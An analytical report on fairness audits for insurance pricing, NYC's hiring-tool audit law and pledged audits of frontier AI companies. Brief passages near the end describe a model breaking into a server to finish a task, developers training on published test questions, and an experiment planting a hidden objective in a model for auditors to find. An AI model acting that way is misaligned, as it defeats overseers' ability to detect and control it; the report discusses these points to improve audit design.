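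Birnbaum proposes an explicit exchange rate of 20 to 1. An insurer should accept a 2 percent loss of efficiency, for instance, if it reduces the disparity by at least 40 percent. The hypothetical insurer that uses medical history and the outside score charges everyone their exact expected cost. If it drops the score, the gap between the groups' average premiums falls by 36 percent, from $160 to $103, but its prices capture 4.2 percent less of the variance in expected costs. That rate of about 8 to 1 is below Birnbaum's threshold, so the insurer could keep the score.

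However, if the regulator measured efficiency by the standard deviation of prices instead of the variance, the loss would be only 2.1 percent and the rate about 17 to 1. The insurer could still keep its score, but if the reduction in disparity were slightly larger, that result would change under one measure and not the other. An exchange rate is therefore useful only once the regulator has defined how to measure both disparity and efficiency.

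### Making the insurer show that the gap is small

Under an ordinary significance test, an insurer passes unless the data show a disparity. Huang and Hooker would reverse this with an equivalence test, a method that drug regulators use to check that two versions of a medicine work alike. The starting assumption, or null hypothesis, is that the gap is too large:

null hypothesis: |gap| ≥ tolerance

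alternative: |gap| < tolerance

The insurer passes only if the data reject the null hypothesis. In practice, the analyst calculates a 90 percent confidence interval, which extends 1.645 standard errors on either side of the measured gap and shows which true gaps are reasonably compatible with the data. There are three possible verdicts:

- **Pass:** the whole interval lies within the tolerance.
- **Fail:** the whole interval lies outside it.
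- **Insufficient information:** the interval crosses the limit, so the data can't settle the question.

The table compares this with significance alone and with the first stage of Colorado's draft. The tolerance is 5 points. The approximation used to calculate the intervals is rough for the smallest samples.

| Approval rates | Applicants per group | 90% interval for the gap, in points | Significance alone | Colorado's draft | Equivalence test |
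|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% and 94% | 100 | −0.5 to 8.5 | Pass | Stop | Insufficient information |
| 98% and 94% | 10,000 | 3.5 to 4.5 | Fail | Stop | Pass |
| 98% and 90% | 50 | 0.3 to 15.7 | Pass | Stop | Insufficient information |
| 98% and 90% | 1,000 | 6.3 to 9.7 | Fail | Test variables | Fail |
| 98% and 97.5% | 50,000 | 0.3 to 0.7 | Fail | Stop | Pass |

Colorado's size limit already protects large insurers whose gaps are trivial, as in the last row. The draft and the equivalence test differ most for small insurers. In the third row, the measured gap is 8 points and the true gap could be 15, but under the draft the insurer stops testing.

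Colorado could not fix this just by deleting the significance step. If an insurer had 50 applicants in each group and a true refusal rate of 4 percent in both, chance alone would produce a gap of 5 points or more about a fifth of the time.

Equivalence testing also changes what insurers gain from data. Under a significance test, a company benefits from having few data, or from dividing them among so many products that nothing is significant. Under an equivalence test, a company with a small gap benefits from more data, because they narrow the interval. The number of applicants needed in each group for an 80 percent chance of passing is roughly

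n = V × (1.645 + 0.842)² ÷ (tolerance − true gap)²

where V adds up each group's approval rate times its refusal rate. An insurer with true approval rates of 98 and 94 percent needs about 4,700 applicants in each group, because its gap is so close to the limit. With rates of 96 and 94 percent, it needs about 650.

When Huang and Hooker test premiums, they require the whole interval to fit within the loose four-fifths band, but apply the 5 percent limit only to the best estimate. An insurer with an estimated gap of 4 percent and an interval from −10 to +20 percent would therefore pass. A regulator that wanted evidence of a small gap would have to apply the 5 percent limit to the whole interval.

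The method also does not correct for a poor measure or poor race data. The insurer in the second row passes even though it refuses group B three times as often. If errors in estimated race shrink the measured gap below the limit, a large enough insurer will pass, because the interval accounts for chance but not mislabelling.

### Who bears the burden, and what happens to small insurers

The rules differ most when the evidence is weak.

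| Rule | Who must show what | If there are too few data |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact lawsuit | The plaintiff shows the disparity and a better alternative; the company shows a business need | The plaintiff usually loses |
| Colorado's draft | The insurer runs the test, but continues only if the data show a gap | The insurer stops |
| New York's guidance | The insurer assesses, explains and searches | Depends on the standard of proof the insurer chose |
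| Equivalence test | The insurer shows that its gap is within the tolerance | The insurer does not pass |

Huang and Hooker think the firm should bear the burden because it controls the system being tested. Their argument is persuasive for a large insurer, which can collect the data and change the model, but a small insurer may be unable to pass however fairly it behaves. With a refusal rate of 4 percent and fewer than about 83 applicants in each group, the interval is wider than the tolerance even if the measured gap is zero. With a refusal rate of 20 percent, the same is true below about 350 applicants per group.

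Many companies in Colorado could fall short. The American Academy of Actuaries raised this problem in each of its letters to the Division, and once specifically mentioned fraternal companies, member-owned societies that sell insurance.

Much depends on what happens after a verdict of "insufficient information". If it counted as a failure, small insurers might give up outside data or leave the state, even if their models were harmless. If it had no consequences, they would be no worse off than under Colorado's draft, and some might prefer never to find out whether their models discriminate. Huang and Hooker say the verdict should lead to more data collection or to a procedure agreed in advance.

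Insurers could pool several years of applications to get a larger sample, though the model may change during that time. They could also include applicants from other states, but the Academy warned that Colorado's applicants may differ from those in the rest of the country. If several small insurers buy the same vendor's score, the regulator could test it once on their combined customers.

A regulator could also give every insurer the same large set of realistic applicant profiles to run through its model. A small company's model can price 50,000 profiles as easily as a large company's. The profiles would need credible data on race, health and credit, and the results would not cover cases that human underwriters decide.

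## What have tests of actual insurance prices found?

In 2017, the news organisation ProPublica and the magazine Consumer Reports compared what car insurers would charge the same made-up driver in different neighbourhoods. In Illinois, nearly every insurer charged her more in mostly minority areas than in other areas with similar claims. All 34 Illinois insurers in the data failed the test in a 2026 reanalysis. A regulator's study of real policies in Washington, D.C., found that Black drivers paid much more than white drivers, but the gap in their claims was proportionally even larger.

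### One driver in every neighbourhood

ProPublica's *How We Examined Racial Discrimination in Auto Insurance Prices* describes how reporters bought quotes by ZIP code from a data company and asked all 50 states and Washington, D.C., for claims data at the same level. Only California, Illinois, Missouri and Texas supplied any. The quotes were for a 30-year-old female teacher with excellent credit, no accidents and a 2016 Toyota Camry. For each insurer, the reporters fitted one curve relating her liability premium to average claims per insured car in minority ZIP codes, and another for the remaining ZIP codes. They then compared the premiums the two curves predicted for riskier areas.

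In Illinois, 33 of 34 insurers charged over 10 percent more in minority ZIP codes. In three other states, the reporters found disparities only in the riskiest ZIP codes, at 21 of 25 insurers in Missouri, 9 of 18 in Texas and 8 of 21 in California. Results were similar for other driver profiles.

Results in Chicago differed from those in the rest of Illinois. Since 1972, state law has required each insurer to charge one price for bodily injury cover throughout the city, though prices for property damage cover can vary. Allstate Indemnity charged 42 percent more in minority ZIP codes outside Chicago, but only 1.5 percent more in those within it. Eight insurers still had gaps above 10 percent in the city.

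### The industry's objection

In *I.I.I.: Why ProPublica Auto Insurance Report Is Inaccurate, Unfair and Irresponsible*, Lynch (2017) accused the reporters of making a beginner's mistake by comparing one person's premium with the claims of everyone in her ZIP code. Lynch was chief actuary at the Insurance Information Institute, an industry-backed group.

In his example, people who drive 10,000 miles a year cost $200 to insure and people who drive 5,000 cost $100, wherever they live. Everyone in one ZIP code drives 10,000 miles, and everyone in a mostly minority ZIP code drives 5,000. An insurer that would charge a 10,000-mile driver $200 in either place is charging what she costs to insure. But that premium is twice the average claims in the minority ZIP code, which would look like discrimination.

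The reporters replied, in Insurance Journal's *ProPublica, Consumer Reports Hit Back, Cite ‘Errors’ in Industry Criticism* (2017), that they had compared ZIP codes with *similar* claims. Lynch's example doesn't apply to that comparison because his two ZIP codes have different claims, but a small change would make it apply. Suppose both ZIP codes average $150 in claims per car, but people in the minority ZIP code drive half as far. Each mile there costs the insurer twice as much, so a driver who covers the same distance in either place costs twice as much to insure in the minority ZIP code. This could explain the Illinois gaps only if residents of minority ZIP codes drove less, or were safer in some other way, than people elsewhere with the same average claims.

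Lynch's point about policy limits seems stronger. The teacher was buying cover of up to $100,000 per injured person, but the Illinois claims data were not adjusted for how much cover people had. If residents of minority ZIP codes bought less, insurers would pay out less there for the same crashes, and the data would understate the cost of covering the teacher. California's data were adjusted for this, and fewer of its insurers had large gaps, but the state's stricter price regulation could also explain that difference.

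Insurers' own claims records could resolve the dispute over ProPublica's findings. ProPublica found one set in a California filing by Nationwide. When it used those figures instead of the state's, the price gap at a Nationwide subsidiary rose from 14 to 21 percent. ProPublica invited other insurers to release their records. The California and Illinois insurance regulators also criticised the report, according to Insurance Journal (2017).

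In 2021 an insurance trade association presented its own figures to state legislators. *Rating Automobile Insurance* (Lynch, 2021) gives percentages that appear to be loss ratios, meaning claims as a share of premiums. In Illinois outside Chicago, the figure was 57.2 percent for minority neighbourhoods and 58.5 percent for others, so minority neighbourhoods paid about 2 percent more for each dollar of claims. In Chicago, Missouri and Texas, they paid slightly less. These figures don't necessarily contradict ProPublica's. A loss ratio covers everyone in a neighbourhood, so an insurer could overcharge careful drivers there, undercharge the others and still have an ordinary ratio.

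### Thirty-four failures

Huang and Hooker reused the Illinois quotes to demonstrate their equivalence test, in which an insurer passes only if the data show that its gap is within the tolerance. They had one quote from each of 34 insurers in each of 923 ZIP codes, 104 of which were at least half non-white. Their regressions controlled for average claims per insured car in the ZIP code and for whether the ZIP code was in Chicago.

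Every insurer failed the test, with estimated gaps ranging from $34 to $158 a year. The paper converts each insurer's percentage gap to dollars using the average premium across all the insurers, $370, so an insurer with below-average prices would have a smaller dollar gap than the one listed.

To pass, an insurer had to meet both a dollar limit of $18.51, which is 5 percent of the average premium, and a ratio limit of 0.80, which allows premiums in minority ZIP codes to be up to 25 percent higher. Only the 5 percent figure comes from Colorado's draft.

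| Insurer | Extra price in minority ZIP codes | 90% interval | Dollar gap | Ratio limit (25%) | Dollar limit ($18.51) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Property & Casualty | 43% | 37% to 49% | $158 | Outside | Outside |
| State Farm Mutual | 25% | 23% to 27% | $92 | Unclear | Outside |
| Geico Casualty | 17% | 16% to 19% | $64 | Within | Outside |
| USAA Casualty | 9.5% | 8% to 11% | $35 | Within | Outside |

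USAA Casualty met the ratio limit comfortably and failed only on the dollar limit. So did 16 other insurers, which makes 17 of the 34. On the ratio alone, 17 insurers would have passed, 9 would have failed and 8 would have had insufficient information. The finding that all 34 failed therefore depends on the stricter dollar limit. No insurer came close to meeting that limit, though, since even the lowest interval starts at nearly 8 percent.

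Premiums averaged 35.5 percent more in minority ZIP codes, while claims per car were only 11.6 percent higher. If premiums rose in full proportion to claims, the higher claims would explain about a third of the difference and leave a gap of 21 percent. Random errors in the claims figures would mostly average out over 104 ZIP codes, so poor data could explain the rest only if the figures consistently understated risk in minority areas, as they would if people there bought less cover.

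### Standard errors when the price never varies

A pricing formula gives the same price for the same details, so any price variation that a regression doesn't explain comes from parts of the formula the auditor didn't include, not from chance. One example is a surcharge for certain areas.

The estimate can still vary, because a different sample of ZIP codes would give a different gap. The usual formula for the standard error gets the size of this variation wrong if it assumes that the unexplained part of the price has the same spread everywhere. For a simple comparison of two groups of ZIP codes, the two formulas are

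usual standard error = √(s² × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

corrected standard error = √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of ZIP codes in each group, s₁ and s₂ are the spreads within each group, and s is a single spread calculated from all of them together.

Suppose there are 100 minority ZIP codes and 800 others. If the unexplained part of the price has a spread of $60 in the minority ZIP codes and $20 in the others, the usual formula gives a standard error of $2.92, but the correct figure is $6.04. If the two spreads are swapped, the usual formula gives $6.04 and the correct figure is $2.92. Because the usual formula can be too low or too high, an auditor can't fix the problem by adding a safety margin.

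Huang and Hooker use a general version of the correction, called a sandwich estimator, which works with any number of controls. Among the Illinois insurers, the corrected standard error ranged from 0.69 to 1.78 times the usual one. The correction didn't change any conclusion about the price gaps, because the gaps were so large.

A similar correction made a much bigger difference to the coefficient-shift test for proxies. The standard error of a shift is the square root of its variance, and

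variance of the shift = variance of first coefficient + variance of second − 2 × covariance

The covariance measures how far the two coefficients move together from sample to sample. Here they move together almost perfectly, because both come from the same prices in the same ZIP codes. According to Huang and Hooker, standard practice leaves this term out. Including it made the standard error of the shift 92 percent smaller on average. (Two regressions on the same claims data would also have closely related coefficients, so the term matters even when the outcome does involve chance.)

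For Farmers Automobile, adding the minority indicator shifted the coefficient on neighbourhood claims by 22 percent. That shift was 1.07 standard errors without the covariance, which could easily be due to chance, and 12.6 with it. Including the covariance raised the number of insurers with a significant shift from zero to all 34. For 16 of them, the shift also exceeded Huang and Hooker's 10 percent minimum for flagging a variable. The paper's discussion gives 17, but its full table shows 16.

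The exercise is good evidence that the usual calculation can miss proxies, but it doesn't show that 16 insurers were using a proxy for race. The variable tested was the state's average claims per car, which the auditors had added as a control, and nothing in the data shows that any insurer used that figure in its prices.

### What neighbourhood quotes leave out

The data also don't include individual customers. A minority ZIP code can have many white residents, and the quotes are all for one careful driver with excellent credit, so they don't show what Black and white people in Illinois paid. They also can't show the effect of credit scores or driving records, which are the same in every quote. The claims figures are from 2012 to 2014, while the quotes are from 2017. The claims figures also combine all insurers, and an insurer whose own customers in an area were unusually costly might have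 had good reason to charge more there.

*Auto Insurance Rates* (2026), a newer study by the algorithm-auditing firm ORCAA, examines insurers' pricing formulas using rating factors filed with the state of Illinois. The average factor for bodily injury cover was 2.57 times as high in Harvey, where 94 percent of residents are non-white, as in Warsaw, where 6 percent are. For property damage, it was 1.67 times as high. But the two places are near opposite ends of the state's price range, and the study doesn't compare their claims. It therefore shows how much location can affect a premium but doesn't establish whether the difference is justified. The data came from Illinois's Secretary of State, who is campaigning to ban the use of ZIP codes and credit scores.

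### Real policies in Washington, D.C.

The District of Columbia's Department of Insurance, Securities and Banking (DISB) could order insurers to hand over their records. Its study covers 2019 to 2021 and used data from 23 insurers (DISB, 2024). ORCAA, which also helped Colorado implement SB 21-169, did the analysis. DISB published the final report, *Evaluating Unintentional Bias in Private Passenger Automobile Insurance*, in November 2024.

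ORCAA used BIFSG to assign each customer to their most likely racial group and focused on policies with one driver and one car. On average, Black drivers paid $1,031 a year, $326 more than white drivers, who paid $705. Hispanic drivers paid $849 and Asian and Pacific Islander drivers paid $722.

The analysts then added controls, including age, driving record, marital status, the age of the car, the amount of cover and any previous lapse in insurance. The gap between Black and white drivers fell by only a sixth, to $271, which is 38 percent of the average premium for white drivers. That would be far above a 5 percent limit, but DISB deliberately set no limit.

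For 237,595 policies from 2019 and 2020, the analysts could also match premiums to claims:

| Estimated race | Average premium | Average claims | Claims per dollar of premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | $710 | $256 | 36 cents |
| Asian and Pacific Islander | $735 | $280 | 38 cents |
| Hispanic | $859 | $370 | 43 cents |
| Black | $1,024 | $612 | 60 cents |

Black drivers paid $314 more than white drivers, but their claims were $355 higher. A regulator that tested premiums would conclude that Black drivers were at a disadvantage, while one that tested loss ratios would conclude that they received more in claims per dollar of premium than any other group.

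The industry and consumer advocates each emphasized the figure that supported their position. Carrier Management (2024) reported that the industry was quick to say the study confirmed that its pricing was not unfairly discriminatory. The Consumer Federation of America's insurance director said in the group's *Landmark Washington Report on Unintentional Bias Finds Racial Premium Gap* (2024) that the findings should lead to changes that prevent unfairness in the market.

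The industry has the stronger narrow actuarial argument, because the claims data give no sign that Black drivers as a group were paying too much for their risk. DISB also wrote that it had no evidence that they drove less safely. Both can be true, because claims depend on more than driving. DISB noted that wealthier people are more likely to park off the street and to pay for minor damage themselves, and that roads are probably better in wealthier neighbourhoods. Insurers have to pay claims whatever their cause, but a city could prevent some of them by repairing roads.

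Group averages can't show whether a particular Black driver with a clean record was overcharged. The study collected no credit scores, home ownership discounts or car values, so it couldn't test the factors that consumer groups object to most. It also had to reduce driving records to three categories because insurers recorded them differently. Among drivers who stayed with the same company, Black drivers' next premium was $35 higher than that of white drivers who had paid the same before and made the same number of claims. This result looks more troubling for insurers, but the missing factors might explain it too.

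The study also doesn't show which insurers were responsible. In *Initiative to Evaluate Unintentional Bias in Private Passenger Automobile Insurance*, DISB promised not to publish any company's data, and the main regression pooled all the companies. If Black drivers more often bought from expensive insurers, there could be a gap even if no insurer charged its own customers differently by race.

Errors in estimated race add some uncertainty. They may add less than in the North Carolina study, where every premium depended on address, because the District bans insurers from setting prices by neighbourhood. But credit and home ownership still vary by neighbourhood, and nobody checked the race estimates against drivers' own answers.

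### From a measurement to a rule

In January 2026, DISB proposed a way to decide which rating factors insurers could use. Legal Aid DC (2026) describes it as three "sieves". A factor could qualify if it has a rational explanation, as a driving record does, if insurers have historically used it, or if it passes a balancing test. The test divides how much the factor adds to predictions of risk by how much of the racial price gap it explains.

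NAMIC's *Draft Initiative to Evaluate Unintentional Bias in Private Passenger Automobile Insurance* (2026) calls for DISB to withdraw the test or revise it substantially. The trade association's best argument is that the result depends on the order in which the regulator tests the factors. Suppose credit scores and home ownership together cut a $100 gap to $30. If credit is tested first, it might cut the gap to $40, leaving $10 for home ownership to explain. If home ownership is tested first, it might cut the gap to $50, leaving $20 for credit. Credit would then explain either $60 or $20 of the gap. One way to avoid this problem would be to use Shapley values, which average over every possible order.

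The American Academy of Actuaries' *Automobile Insurance Balancing Test* (2026) recommends testing every factor, including those that seem obviously related to risk, and doing it centrally with data from the whole industry. That would help small insurers and ensure that everyone used the same method. The actuaries would use judgement to weigh how well a factor predicts risk against its racial impact, rather than rely on a ratio, which they consider hard to interpret. Legal Aid DC wants a stricter approach that would drop the exemption for historical factors and ban the use of credit information, education, home ownership and location.

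The proposal was still receiving comments in July 2026. Neighbouring Maryland is at an earlier stage. A workgroup there recommended only further study of car insurance, so the Maryland General Assembly (2026) ordered another study, this time with specific policy options for reducing premiums and unjustified racial disparities.

### Would passing a test make prices fairer?

No US insurance regulator has enforced a numerical discrimination test, so researchers can't compare prices before and after one took effect. The evidence on what such a test would do is indirect, and some of it is discouraging.

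One problem is price optimisation, which means setting prices partly by what customers will tolerate. Huang and Hooker say it can undo the fairness of a cost model, citing two 2025 working papers by Huang and Shimao, one of them with a third researcher.

A textbook pricing formula shows how. An insurer that wants the highest profit would charge

price = cost × e ÷ (e − 1)

where e is the percentage of customers it loses when it raises the price by 1 percent. Suppose its cost model is perfectly fair and gives everyone in groups A and B an expected cost of $500. If e is 6 in group A and 4 in group B, perhaps because people in B have less time to shop around, the insurer would charge $600 and $667. Group B would pay 11 percent more for the same risk. The insurer wouldn't need to know anyone's race, only which customers tend to renew without comparing prices.

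How people buy insurance can also affect what they pay. In the D.C. data, quotes from agents were lower than those from other channels, and Black customers were less likely to use agents. DISB didn't establish why, and an audit of the cost model would not have revealed this pattern.

This is a good reason to test the premiums people pay, which much of the technical research does not do. Boonen and colleagues, for instance, look for insurance models that balance accuracy against several kinds of fairness, but they deliberately leave out competition and customer loyalty.

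The remedy for a failed test can also have side effects. The American Academy of Actuaries cites a 2025 paper from the Casualty Actuarial Society, a professional body, on what happens when a regulator bans a variable. Suppose high-risk customers cost $600 each in claims and low-risk ones $400, and insurers may no longer tell them apart. An insurer with 80 percent high-risk customers must charge everyone $560, while one with 20 percent can charge $440. The same person would pay $120 more at the first company, which would probably lose customers quickly. The actuaries also warn that insurers might use similar variables in marketing or underwriting instead, which a test of premiums would not detect.

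Finally, a fairness rule can weaken an insurer's reason to improve its model. Huang and Hooker cite research from 2022 and 2025 which found that firms invest less in accuracy when they expect to have to equalise outcomes, in the very settings where better models would help most. In the earlier example with 20 bad risks in group A and 40 in group B, an insurer that must refuse equal numbers from each group can get at most 90 percent of its decisions right, so it has no reason to pay for a model more accurate than that. If the rule allowed a gap of 5 percentage points, the maximum would be 92.5 percent.

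## What do the insurance mandates show about required audits of AI?

Passing a law that requires an audit is easier than deciding what the auditor should measure and what should happen after a bad result. Colorado drafted a detailed test for life insurers but has not adopted it. New York City's much simpler test of hiring software took effect in 2023, but the city set no pass mark and did little to check that employers complied. In December 2026, six AI companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month to "monitor model safety," but that phrase does not specify what the auditors will test.

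### New York City's rules for hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain automated tools to screen job applicants or choose staff for promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The city passed the law at the end of 2021. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) held two hearings and revised its draft rules twice before enforcement began on 5 July 2023, according to CIO Dive.

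According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgement. An employer that gave the software's score and an interviewer's score equal weight could avoid the audit.

The required calculation is short. If the tool selects applicants, the auditor works out the percentage it selects from each group. If it scores them, the auditor works out the percentage of each group that scores above the median for everyone. The impact ratio is then

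impact ratio = group's rate ÷ highest group's rate

If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.45 ÷ 0.50 = 0.9. Auditors calculate these ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. They don't have to test for age or disability.

The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Each violation can cost the employer up to $1,500 a day. But the law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with an impact ratio of 0.3 complies as long as it posts the figure. The city's Commission on Human Rights could still pursue that employer under separate discrimination laws.

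Employers hire their own auditors, and the rules give them a lot of discretion. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that auditors must decide for themselves how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors may pool data from several employers and leave out groups that make up less than 2 percent of the data. If there are too few real applicants for a statistically significant result, they may use "test data", which the rules define only as any data not collected from the tool's actual use.

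### What employers posted

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators looked for audit reports and notices from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. These low numbers don't prove that the other employers broke the law, because each employer decides whether its software falls under the rules. An outsider can't tell an employer with no covered tool from one that is ignoring the law.

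Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues did a larger search for *Auditing the Audits* (2025) and found 44 reports containing 116 audits published between July 2023 and early November 2024. Only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies had one. The search took hundreds of hours because the city kept no central list. Some employers also replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address.

Some of the audits could not have detected bias. In at least one, the auditor used a random number function to generate scores for fake applicants. Random scores come out roughly equal across groups whatever the real tool does. The test data in another audit gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

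A more common problem was missing information about applicants. In 83 percent of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some of the people the tool had evaluated. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If the tool selected *s* of the *n* applicants known to belong to a group, and *x* applicants are of unknown group, the group's true selection rate lies between

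s ÷ (n + x) and (s + x) ÷ (n + x)

Suppose another 60 people applied in the example above without stating their sex. If they were all women and the tool rejected them all, the selection rate for women would be 45 ÷ 160, or 28 percent. If it selected them all, the rate would be 105 ÷ 160, or 66 percent. If the men's rate stayed at 50 percent, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's could be anywhere from 0.56 to 1.31, although the employer would post 0.9.

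In 53 percent of the audits, at least one reported ratio was below 0.8, a sign of adverse impact under the four-fifths rule. Where auditors disclosed how many people had missing data, 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case, in which everyone with missing data belongs to a single group. The figure falls to 28 percent if people with missing data belong to each group in the same proportions as the other applicants.

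Auditors applied even the simple impact ratio formula inconsistently. The ratio divides a group's rate by the highest group's rate, so it should never exceed 1. But 54 percent of the audits contained a ratio above 1, mostly because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the benchmark.

Some auditors also gave verdicts, which the law doesn't require. One issued "passes" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had issued a failing verdict.

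### How the city checked

DCWP relied mainly on complaints, and its commissioner told the city council in June 2025 that it had not received many. According to *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (Mayuga, 2025), the agency had no expertise in AI or discrimination and got no new resources to make up for this.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the agency's first two years of enforcement. Hoodline (2026) reports that the agency had received two complaints. One reason may be that 75 percent of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the agency, according to DLA Piper. But complaints are a weak way to enforce this law even when they reach the agency, because a rejected applicant sees only one decision and a difference in selection rates shows up only across thousands of them. Consumer Reports' *New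 Research* found that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the posted audits.

DCWP reviewed the audits posted by 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations.

Enforcement may become tougher. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency got a new commissioner, Sam Levine, in 2026, along with more staff, a larger budget and a research and analytics division. It also lists automated hiring tools among the things companies should check. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine wants to emphasise enforcing existing laws. Tougher enforcement could produce more audits and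 fewer careless ones, but an employer could still post a terrible ratio and comply. The New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

### Audits of frontier AI companies

Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, have now promised audits too. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House in September 2026. It contained four commitments and no dates, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced deadlines. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to have a board committee review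 its compliance.

The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The most specific part is that controls should ensure models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. An auditor could count cases of unexpected access, but would first need a list of the systems each model is allowed to use.

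The federal government has a separate voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. Nolan reported in August that it has kept the text private (*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026).

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them using standardised protocols. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The Act sets no numerical limit on how often a model may fail.

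| Audit duty | What the tester measures | Who tests | Numerical limit | If the result is bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's draft for life insurers | Approvals and premiums by estimated race | The insurer | 5 points or 5 percent | Test the variables and fix any that contribute |
| Local Law 144 | Selection or scoring rates by race and sex | An independent auditor | None | Post it |
| White House accord | "Model safety" | An internal team and an external auditor | None announced | No penalty, since the pledges are voluntary |
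| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Systemic risks | The developer | None | Reduce the risk |

### Define the harm before choosing a measure

Washington, D.C.'s study of car insurance found much higher prices for Black drivers, but no sign that those prices exceeded the drivers' risk. More data would not settle whether a higher price is itself a harm or is one only when it exceeds the risk.

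A regulator can't avoid this choice by testing for every definition of fairness. Huang and Hooker cite proofs that no system can satisfy several common definitions at once unless the groups have the same underlying rates, so a company that passes under one definition may have to fail under another.

"Model safety" is vaguer than either description of the insurance gap. A model might refuse every request for help with a weapon, but break into a server when that is the quickest way to finish a task. An auditor who tested only whether the model refuses such requests would report no problems.

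Measurements are worth publishing early because they help people argue about the harm, which they may never agree on. The D.C. regulator set no limit, and its study still gave both sides better facts than they had before. But nobody should call a result a pass without an agreed harm, and some hiring auditors did.

### Settle who may hold the data

Xin and colleagues note that the distortion caused by errors in estimated race also arises outside insurance, in any regression audit that uses systematically wrong labels for a protected trait. The hiring audits show that permission to collect data on protected traits is not enough if many people don't answer.

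An auditor of a frontier model may need records of how people use it, reports of past incidents and access to the model itself. Companies have a strong reason to object to sharing these, because a leak could expose private conversations or the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that anyone would need to run a copy.

Gerchick and colleagues suggest letting the auditor run any test it likes through a remote interface without seeing the weights, which would partly meet this objection. A law would have to specify this arrangement, because an auditor that depends on the company for its fee is in a poor position to demand it. According to interviews they cite, Local Law 144's auditors often had serious trouble getting the data they wanted.

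### Fix the test, limits and consequences in advance

Colorado's draft would let an insurer choose its control variables after seeing the results. Local Law 144 lets an auditor leave out time periods if it discloses that it did so. Either choice could turn a bad result into a good one even if everyone reports truthfully.

Huang and Hooker propose that auditors commit to the whole procedure beforehand, including the sample size and what happens after a failure. The last part is easy to neglect. Local Law 144, for example, specifies a formula but no consequence for a bad result, so nothing changes unless someone else decides to act.

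However, advance notice makes a test easier to game, in AI as in insurance. An AI developer could train a model on the published test questions, which would raise its score without making the model safer.

Schools deal with this by publishing the syllabus and keeping the exam questions secret. An AI regulator could likewise publish the method, the limits and the penalties, then write new test cases for each audit. The federal framework is private, so outsiders can't see the rules either. In a letter published in September by the advocacy group ARI (2026), a coalition urged the White House to release the framework.

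### Let an audit end without a verdict

The hiring example, where missing data allowed a ratio of anything from 0.56 to 1.31, calls for the equivalence test's third verdict, insufficient information.

It matters even more for rare failures. Suppose an auditor runs a model on *n* independent tasks and it never misbehaves. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result, at 95 percent confidence, is about

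3 ÷ n

After 1,000 clean runs, the true rate of misbehavior could still be 0.3 percent. At that rate, a model that carries out a million tasks a day would misbehave 3,000 times a day. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the auditor would need about 300,000 clean runs on tasks that resemble the model's real work. An auditor who stopped at 1,000 should report insufficient information.

Companies might treat this verdict as permission to carry on, so the law has to state what happens in the meantime. Waiting could be unfair to small insurers, but a large AI developer can usually pay for more test runs.

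### Check the test on cases with known answers

Colorado's test for proxies gives the wrong answer in simple invented cases, such as the insurer that prices on the outside score alone. A regulator could find such faults with a spreadsheet before any company had to run the test. Xin and colleagues made a similar check with data on real people, comparing voters' estimated race with the race they had reported.

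New York City could have tested hiring audits by giving auditors a tool that the city had built to reject qualified women. An auditor who replaced the tool's scores with random numbers would have approved the tool.

AI researchers can plant a flaw in a model and see whether auditors find it. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate. Three teams found the objective. The fourth team, which could see the model's answers but not its weights or training data, did not find it.

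A planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arises by accident, so a test that finds planted flaws may not work in general. But a test that misses a flaw its own designers planted is not ready for use in a law.

### Audit the deployed system as well as the model

Price optimisation can make an insurer's prices unfair even when its cost model is fair. Huang and Hooker cite a similar case from advertising. An algorithm that did not use gender showed adverts for science and engineering careers to fewer women because it minimised cost, and competing advertisers had pushed up the price of reaching women. An audit that checked only whether gender was an input would have missed this disparity.

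Local Law 144's use of the median can also miss a disparity among the highest scorers. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each are above the median. The impact ratio is 1, which indicates no disparity. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, the selection rates are 15 percent for men and 5 percent for women, and the ratio is 0.33. Pooling adds to the problem, because an employer can post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants.

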